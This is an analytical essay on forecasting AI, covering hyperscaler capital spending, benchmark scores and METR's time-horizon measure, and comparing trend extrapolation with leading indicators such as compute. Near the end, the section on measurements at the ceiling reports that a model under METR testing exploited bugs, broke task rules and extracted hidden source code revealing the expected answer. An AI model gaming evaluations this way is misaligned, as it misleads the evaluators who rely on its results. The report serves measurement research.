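Company guidance is the most direct indicator, but it rarely extends beyond the current year. The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from about 640 billion dollars in January to 695–725 billion in April, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and to 720–745 billion in July. For 2027, companies have so far given only vague guidance such as "meaningfully more". Guidance can also falsely signal a slowdown. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on several gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later.

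TSMC's sales and its capital budget are easy to confuse as indicators. Sales show how many chips customers are buying now, while the budget, about 54 billion dollars for 2026, pays for factories and equipment that will make chips in later years. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called the budget a good leading indicator because TSMC talks to all the hyperscalers and has to invest before they do. The budget rose by 32%, close to the 36% growth the bank forecast for AI and cloud spending, but both figures were far too low as forecasts of spending growth in 2026. Since new factories take years to build, the budget may be a better guide to 2028, though this can't be checked yet.

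An order backlog is work that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet recorded as revenue. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Google Cloud's backlog almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to over $460 billion. Google expected a little over half of it to become revenue within 24 months, according to Particle.news' *Wall Street Lifts AI Capex Outlook to $1 Trillion*. Backlogs therefore extend further ahead than guidance, and the jump reported in April came before Alphabet raised its spending plans again in July. But backlogs indicate only the demand for computing, not when a company can supply it. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) describes $80 billion of orders for Microsoft's cloud that the company could not fulfil because it lacked power.

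The companies' commitments to suppliers indicate future spending more directly. At the end of September 2026, Google had 924 billion dollars of future purchase commitments and another 152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not begun. These amounts cover several years and include energy as well as equipment, so they cannot simply be divided into annual forecasts.

Chip output limits how much the hyperscalers can buy, but forecasters have misjudged that limit. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. In August 2023, one forecast put the industry's capacity for TSMC's main packaging method at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. By January 2025, a later model projected that TSMC alone would exceed 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A forecast of AI spending that used the first figure as a ceiling would have been far too low.

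Requests to connect data centres to the power grid are among the indicators with the longest lead times. A connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. However, the requests show intentions more than commitments, because a developer can apply in several places for a single project and build in whichever gets power first. The total may therefore count the same data centre more than once.

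Satellite images show which projects are under construction, often a year or more before they open. They are less useful for tracking spending, because servers and networking equipment arrive late and sit indoors. Such equipment made up about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The record computing capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Part of that growth may come from companies concentrating their chips at fewer sites, so it doesn't measure growth in total capacity.

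### When chip purchases led spending

Chip sales allow a longer test of leading indicators than TSMC's single forecast for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide quarterly spending on AI chips quadrupled during 2023, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the last, in constant 2025 dollars. The hyperscalers' total capital spending fell that year. At the end of 2023, a trend model based on the latest year would have predicted another small fall, while the growth in chip purchases correctly indicated that capital spending would rise sharply.

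Estimates of chip spending were much less useful for predicting how much hyperscaler capital spending would grow. Chip spending in the last quarter of 2024 was 148% higher than a year earlier, yet hyperscaler spending grew by about 70% in 2025. Growth in chip spending then fell to 56% by the end of 2025, which might have suggested a slowdown, but hyperscaler spending is on course to grow slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025. Chips were at first a small part of capital spending, so spending on them could multiply without changing the total much. As their share rose, the relationship between the two growth rates changed, and a coefficient estimated in 2024 would have been wrong a year later. Epoch AI also compiled the chip estimates afterwards, though Nvidia's quarterly results would have shown the 2023 surge at the time.

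### More equipment or higher prices

A rise in capital spending can mean more equipment, better equipment or higher prices for the same equipment. Meta raised its guidance in April partly because components had become more expensive. The news site Parameter reports that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its increase to component costs. That amount is roughly a third of the rise in the four companies' combined guidance between January and April. Some of the analysts' error for 2026 therefore came from misjudging prices, and a trend forecast that came close in dollars may have overestimated the amount of equipment.

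Bajarin expects price to matter even more for the chip industry as a whole. His firm forecasts that the number of chips sold will rise by only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price rises by nearly 185%, raising revenue by about 260%. The average rises partly because buyers switch from simple chips to powerful ones, not only because of inflation. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce likewise cites both larger shipments and more expensive components for its forecast that cloud providers will spend over 1.5 trillion dollars in 2027.

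Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. A forecaster who converts dollars into computing power at a constant rate will therefore get the timing of growth in computing power wrong, even if the spending forecast is right.

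### Slower growth in chip capacity

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not yet appear in its sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

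This slower growth doesn't mean spending is slowing. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows by 49%, spending on chips must grow by about 68% a year, close to the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. The match is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

Growth rates depend on how capacity is measured. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock of computing power, as opposed to new sales, grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how many requests all the chips sold so far could serve at once when running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents have to keep long documents and histories in memory, and Blackwell chips are much better at this than their predecessors.

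The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains why Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly from now on. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. The move from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 also raised capacity per chip eightfold in Epoch AI's model, and the next step should raise it only about 2.2-fold. Because the next chip's specifications are known before anyone installs it, a leading indicator can reveal this kind of change, which trend extrapolation would miss. These capacity figures are theoretical, and in a check with one real AI model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput.

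### The telecom boom and bust

No forecast since 2023 has been tested by a large fall in spending. The best-known precedent in the technology industry is the telecom boom that followed the American deregulation of 1996. Companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable, and many investors relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic briefly grew about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but the mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko later estimated that it then roughly doubled each year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 each year, so after three years the claim overstated traffic by a factor of almost 250.

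Orders were misleading too. Equipment makers lent money to young telecom companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment, and customers worried about shortages ordered more than they needed. When funding ran out, many of those orders disappeared. Cisco, the largest maker of networking equipment, wrote off more than two billion dollars of inventory in 2001, and the telecom company WorldCom went bankrupt the following year. A trend model would have missed the turn, as would a model based on traffic claims or orders. Chow and Choy's model, which did not rely on orders alone, did predict the turn in chip sales.

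AI spending has some of the same features. Edwards reports that OpenAI was to receive $40 billion from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell it chips or computing power. Orders that suppliers finance are weaker evidence of final demand than orders that customers pay for out of revenue. But Jessica Wachter, a finance professor quoted by Dow Jones, cites rapid revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that people are willing to pay for AI.

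The size of past booms has not been a reliable ceiling for AI spending. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscaler spending would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom peak as a share of the economy. The four companies' guidance has since passed that level. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different warning sign, arguing that spending booms end when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. As of September, S&P Global considered the AI boom less fragile than the telecom boom because companies had paid for more of it with their own cash. It saw the main risk as a shift to debt before the returns arrive.

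Capital spending at the five hyperscalers has begun to exceed their cash from operations, roughly when a trend model predicted. Using data up to the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the companies' cash capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%, and that the two would cross around the third quarter. In their most recent quarter, the five spent 230.4 billion dollars on property and equipment, 31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The same method was less accurate for Alphabet and Meta individually. It predicted that Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both spent more than their operations generated in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's quarter included a European fine and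 a large bill for inventory, so its shortfall may not last.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors reacted badly to the spending. Alphabet lost 12.3% of its market value, about 500 billion dollars, in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports that Amazon fell by about 7% in after-hours trading. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. The managers also made their largest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006.

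When higher spending helps cause a fall in share prices, the fall is hard to read as a forecast of lower spending. Alphabet's shares had already dropped 7% in July, the day after the company raised its spending plans for 2026, and it did not lower those plans in October. Falling share prices could still restrain spending later by making it more expensive to raise money, especially now that most of the companies need outside funds or existing reserves to cover their spending.

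So far, the plans have hardly changed. The four companies' guidance for 2026 went from 720–745 billion dollars in July to 720–740 billion in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by 5 billion, while Microsoft cut its figure by 5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In mid-November Nvidia forecast revenue of 130 billion dollars for its next quarter, according to another German article, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Moody's still expected the five hyperscalers and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend a combined total of over a trillion dollars in 2027. But the hyperscalers last updated their guidance in late October, before much of the sell-off, and on their usual schedule they will next update it in early 2027.

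The forecasts for 2027 differ enough to make that year a useful test. The consensus in Vanguard's series implies growth of about 42%, to $1.1 trillion, followed by three years with almost no growth. Nvidia's Colette Kress predicted in August that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, roughly 63% more than analysts then expected for 2026. Extrapolating the latest growth rate gives a rise of 75–80%.

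## Benchmark scores: release date against training compute

Much of the hyperscalers' capital spending goes to chips, some of which developers use to train new AI models. Because a model's training ends before anyone can test it, training compute is a natural leading indicator of benchmark scores. The competing trend extrapolation predicts scores from release dates alone.

### Early forecasts from training compute

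Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches, building on two earlier studies. In one, David Owen (2024) tested whether training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Compute predicted overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which use the published benchmark scores of models that other people have already trained. An ordinary scaling law requires a developer to train a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues found that a single weighted sum of each model's scores, called the first principal component or PC-1, accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. Its weights capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

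Within one family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$z = k\log F + b.$$

Here $z$ is the capability score, $k$ is the gain from extra compute, and $b$ reflects the quality of the family's algorithms and data. A forecaster can estimate $k$ and $b$ from a family's small models and predict how a larger one will score. But $b$ is unknown for a family that does not exist yet, and a forecast that reuses an old family's value will tend to be too low because it leaves out later improvements in algorithms.

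### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of getting from an input $x$, either release date or the logarithm of training compute, to a benchmark score $y$. The two direct routes fit an S-shaped curve:

$$y = \sigma(ax+b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The other four routes first predict a general capability score $z$ with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score:

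$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez+f).$$

The variable $z$ was either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which has the same form as the direct route's equation. Adding a capability score therefore doesn't make the curve more flexible, but it lets the forecaster use more data. The direct routes use only the leading models' scores on one benchmark, while the two-step routes fit the straight line to the leading models and the S-curve to all the models.

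Developers often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues therefore adjusted training compute before using it as an input. Their "scaled" compute is the smallest amount that would reach the same training performance according to a standard scaling law. It covers only initial training, not later fine-tuning or the computation a model uses while answering.

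### The backtest

The data cover six benchmarks and 38 open-weight models released from March 2023 to September 2024. The benchmarks test instruction following (IFEval), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA) and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro). Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They backtested each method with an expanding window, predicting each of the last three groups from all the groups before it.

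The first test measured how well release date and training compute each predict the scores of all models, good and bad. An RMSE of 0.10 means the predictions typically miss by 10 percentage points.

| Predictor | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

They then tested the six full routes on frontier models only. With release date as the input, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. With compute as the input, it is on the frontier if no model trained with less compute scored higher.

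| Route | RMSE from compute, frontier | RMSE from release date, frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Training compute predicted benchmark scores better than release date did across all models, but the two were nearly equal in direct forecasts of the frontier. When the forecasts used PC-1 as an intermediate step, the error was 22% lower with release date than with compute.

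Predicting benchmark scores from compute by way of Elo gave the least accurate forecasts, although a straight line from compute to Elo fitted the full data well. All four straight-line fits of this kind explained more than 91% of the variation among frontier models, so a good fit was again a poor indicator of forecasting accuracy.

### Why compute does better across all models

Developers release large and small models at the same time. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, while the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 17%. A forecast based only on release date would predict the same score for both models. One based on training compute would predict a higher score for Qwen2.5-72B, since Alibaba used more than 100 times as much compute to train it.

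Training compute's advantage over release date as a predictor largely disappears at the frontier. Developers of record-setting models tend to use about as much compute as they can get, so a model's release date roughly indicates how much compute it used. The date also reflects progress in algorithms and training data, which compute doesn't measure. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 24% on MMLU-Pro. Nine months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 47% with about half as much training compute.

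The comparison also favours the compute-based forecasts, because they use the actual training compute of each later model. Someone forecasting next year's best score would have to predict that compute.

If the forecaster assumes that compute will keep growing at a constant rate, the logarithm of compute rises linearly with the date. Forecasting from compute then produces another S-curve over time, just as Wright's law becomes Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Compute can improve the forecast only if the forecaster has reason to expect its growth to change, perhaps from chip orders or data-centre construction. PC-1 and Elo have an even larger advantage in the first table, because nobody can measure them until the model exists.

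The frontier results rest on very few models. In the published data, only nine of the 38 models set a new record on MMLU-Pro when they came out. Five are in the first group, which the backtest uses only for fitting. That leaves four records to predict, with no more than two in any test period. The other five benchmarks add little independent evidence, since the same few models lead on several of them. One unusual release could therefore account for the gap between 0.082 and 0.105. The two columns also cover partly different models, because a small model can lead for its compute without holding the overall record.

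Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead. It also leaves out closed models such as GPT-4, so its "frontier" is the best of the open-weight models in the sample.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks that test AI agents, which use tools to complete longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering on a scale where the work of human experts scores 1.

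The forecast used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict benchmark scores. This method ranked second in the backtest. It was chosen because developers of leading models rarely publish training compute, and many of those models lack scores on the several benchmarks needed to compute PC-1.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and tells it how to proceed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made one forecast for simple scaffolds and another for the best available. The table compares both with the records at the end of 2024 and 2025, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

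| Benchmark | Record, end of 2024 | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Record, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best-scaffold trend forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. A forecast of no change from the end of 2024 would have been 9 points too low for SWE-bench Verified and 47 points too low for Cybench, so the trend was clearly more accurate, especially for Cybench. For RE-Bench, the trend forecast was 0.40 too low, compared with 0.52 for no change.

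The simple-scaffold forecasts for the first two benchmarks can't be scored against these records because the records come from more elaborate setups. The RE-Bench comparison is also imperfect because METR had put little effort into improving the scaffolds behind the original data, and the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks.

Even so, RE-Bench scores rose much faster than the central forecast, which was that AI would reach the experts' score of 1 around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came out about a year earlier, in November 2025. The 95% confidence interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included that date, but it was almost eight years wide, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

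Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models, which use more computation while answering. This could explain why the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts were too low, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes a similar overestimate. The forecasting group's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual result was 74.5%.

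The assumed ceiling may be partly responsible. The S-curve for SWE-bench Verified levels off at 100%, but Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. When Epoch AI ran many models itself, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them. It still doubts that faulty problems alone kept the record near 80%, and considers chance a possible explanation.

These outcomes test the trend model but not its rival, since Pimpale and colleagues published no compute-based forecasts for the three benchmarks.

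### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, until the best models approach its ceiling. PC-1 stops rising once all the benchmarks behind it reach theirs, and an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which avoids both problems. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

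$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models become capable enough.

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. For example, if an old model was tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, the scores of a model released between them and tested on both sets show how much harder the second set is. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they set the difficulty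 of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and, for a similar reason, fixed its slope at 1.

The method uses neither release dates nor compute, so it doesn't force capability to follow a straight line over time. The record still rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, this rate would raise the best score from 16% to 50% in one year, to 84% in the next and to 96% in the third. Steady progress on the index can therefore appear on a single benchmark as a sudden jump followed by stagnation.

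The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points. Ho and colleagues extrapolated to about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI scale.

### Progress since the extrapolation

The next table extrapolates from the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 13.1 ECI points a year. It compares the projected scores with those of four later record-holders in data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

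| Model | Release | ECI | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.0 |

Progress has been slightly faster than the extrapolation. At 0.67 units a year, the top of the confidence interval, the index would have reached 161.3 when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, just below that model's score, and 163.4 when Claude Fable 5 came out, about a point above its score. No model then beat the record for at least two months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The extrapolated line rises from 164 to 166 during September and October 2026, so Astra was close to it too. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, which can change old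 scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161 in the September data to 162 in Lee's comparison.

A forecast made in mid-2024 would have been much less accurate. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one structural break, they found growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Extrapolating at the slower rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given about 147 for June 2026. That is some 16 points below the actual record, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

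The break test wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so its result is weak evidence on its own. Newer data strengthen the case for an acceleration. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The scores so far don't show whether a forecaster in 2025 should have used the whole history or only the years after the break. Extending the post-break rate from GPT-5 gives 163.7 for June 2026, which is higher than Claude Fable 5's score by about as much as the table's extrapolation is lower.

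A forecast of the index also predicts particular abilities only roughly. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

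### How much of the trend comes from compute

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of algorithms with the equation $C_m = k\log F_m + b$, where $C_m$ is a model's capability score, $F_m$ is its training compute, and $b$ rises as algorithms improve. They estimated from three families of Llama models that $k$ is 0.168. Training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year, which would raise the score by 0.23 to 0.30 units a year. They estimate that better algorithms add another 0.30. The total is close to the observed rise of 0.55 units a year, so compute and algorithms each account for roughly half.

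This split makes compute useful for forecasting what happens if compute growth slows, which the backtest could not show. If growth in training compute stopped, the calendar trend would still predict a gain of 13 ECI points a year, while the compute equation would predict about 7. But the second figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 12, and estimates of $k$ range from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. The forecaster also has to extrapolate $b$ over time, so about half of the compute-based forecast is a calendar trend.

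The acceleration in 2024 probably came from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the shift to reasoning models, which set every new record in their data after October 2024. A forecaster who knew the future path of training compute exactly, but assumed that algorithms would improve at the old rate, would probably have missed the acceleration too.

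## METR's time horizon: the calendar trend against computing power

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so a forecast score of 192 gives little idea of what such an AI could do. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time. Its record goes back to 2019, and METR published an extrapolation in March 2025, so we can check the forecast against AI models released since then.

### How METR measures a time horizon

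METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), describes a test of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

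METR estimates a time horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where METR has no usable attempts.
2. An AI, equipped with software tools, attempts each task about eight times. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to task length.

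The curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark forecasts. The AI's 50% time horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If the ratio is five, an AI with a time horizon of one hour has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 12% chance on a ten-hour task.

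A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

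### The forecast of March 2025

METR regresses the logarithm of the time horizon on release date, without using data on compute. In the revised paper, the time horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Between the two ends of the record, the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which is 10.7 doublings, or one every 206 days. Extending the trend, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

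METR also saw signs of a faster pace. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was well above the long-run trend line. METR later estimated 109 days for all models since 2024 on the same test. A doubling time of four months (about 122 days) lies between these two figures. But the 109-day estimate uses models released after the forecast, so 143 days is the fairer comparison in a backtest.

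All three trends in the table start at one hour in February 2025 and are compared with METR's later measurements, in hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, the news site The Decoder reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval.

| AI model | Seven-month doubling | 143-day doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured | 95% interval |
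|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 12 | 5–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4.0 | 7.9 | 11 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 4.9 | 11 | 16 | 11, if cheating counts as failure | 5–40 |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low every time. For Claude Opus 4.6, a year after the forecast origin, its forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, and it predicted just under half of the doublings that occurred. For the same model, the 143-day trend was too low by a factor of two and the four-month trend by a factor of 1.5. Only the four-month trend's forecasts fell inside all five intervals.

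This is weaker evidence than five separate successes would be, because METR gave every model the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise all the results together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's time horizon.

### A new version of the test

Some of the miss comes from a change in the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed its testing software, which had a small effect. The forecast's starting value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, hardly changed, going from 56 to 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106.

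The time horizon estimates for other models changed much more. Those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

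Costa estimates that one doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, which allows a rough correction. Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new version, or about 3.0 on the old one. Its time horizon would then be about 7 hours instead of 12. The four-month trend, starting from 56 minutes, predicts 7.5 hours and would have been almost exactly right. The seven-month trend predicts 3.1 hours and would still have been too low by more than half.

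METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. According to Metavert, the correction lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 to 12 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 in METR's data is now 129 days (104 to 158). At that pace, a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 would reach one working month around June 2027, a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

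### Measurements at the ceiling

METR's test can't confirm such a forecast, because its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

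Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do one. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the longest group and has estimated how long the others take.

Cheating makes the longest measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

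METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a measurement that has to be interpreted using the trend can't also independently test the trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

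### A forecast from compute

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to the time horizon if growth in compute slowed. Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon $Y$ depend on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling training compute. The other equation describes how algorithms improve, through experiments that also use compute, $E$:

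$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\phi}E^{\lambda}.$$

A positive $\phi$ means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to $E^\lambda/A^\phi$. Progress slows when $A^\phi$ grows faster than $E^\lambda$ and speeds up when it grows more slowly. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at $\lambda/\phi$ times the growth rate of experimental compute.

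Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, $g_C$, and the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right)g_C.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms held fixed. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so within the model $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If $\gamma$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

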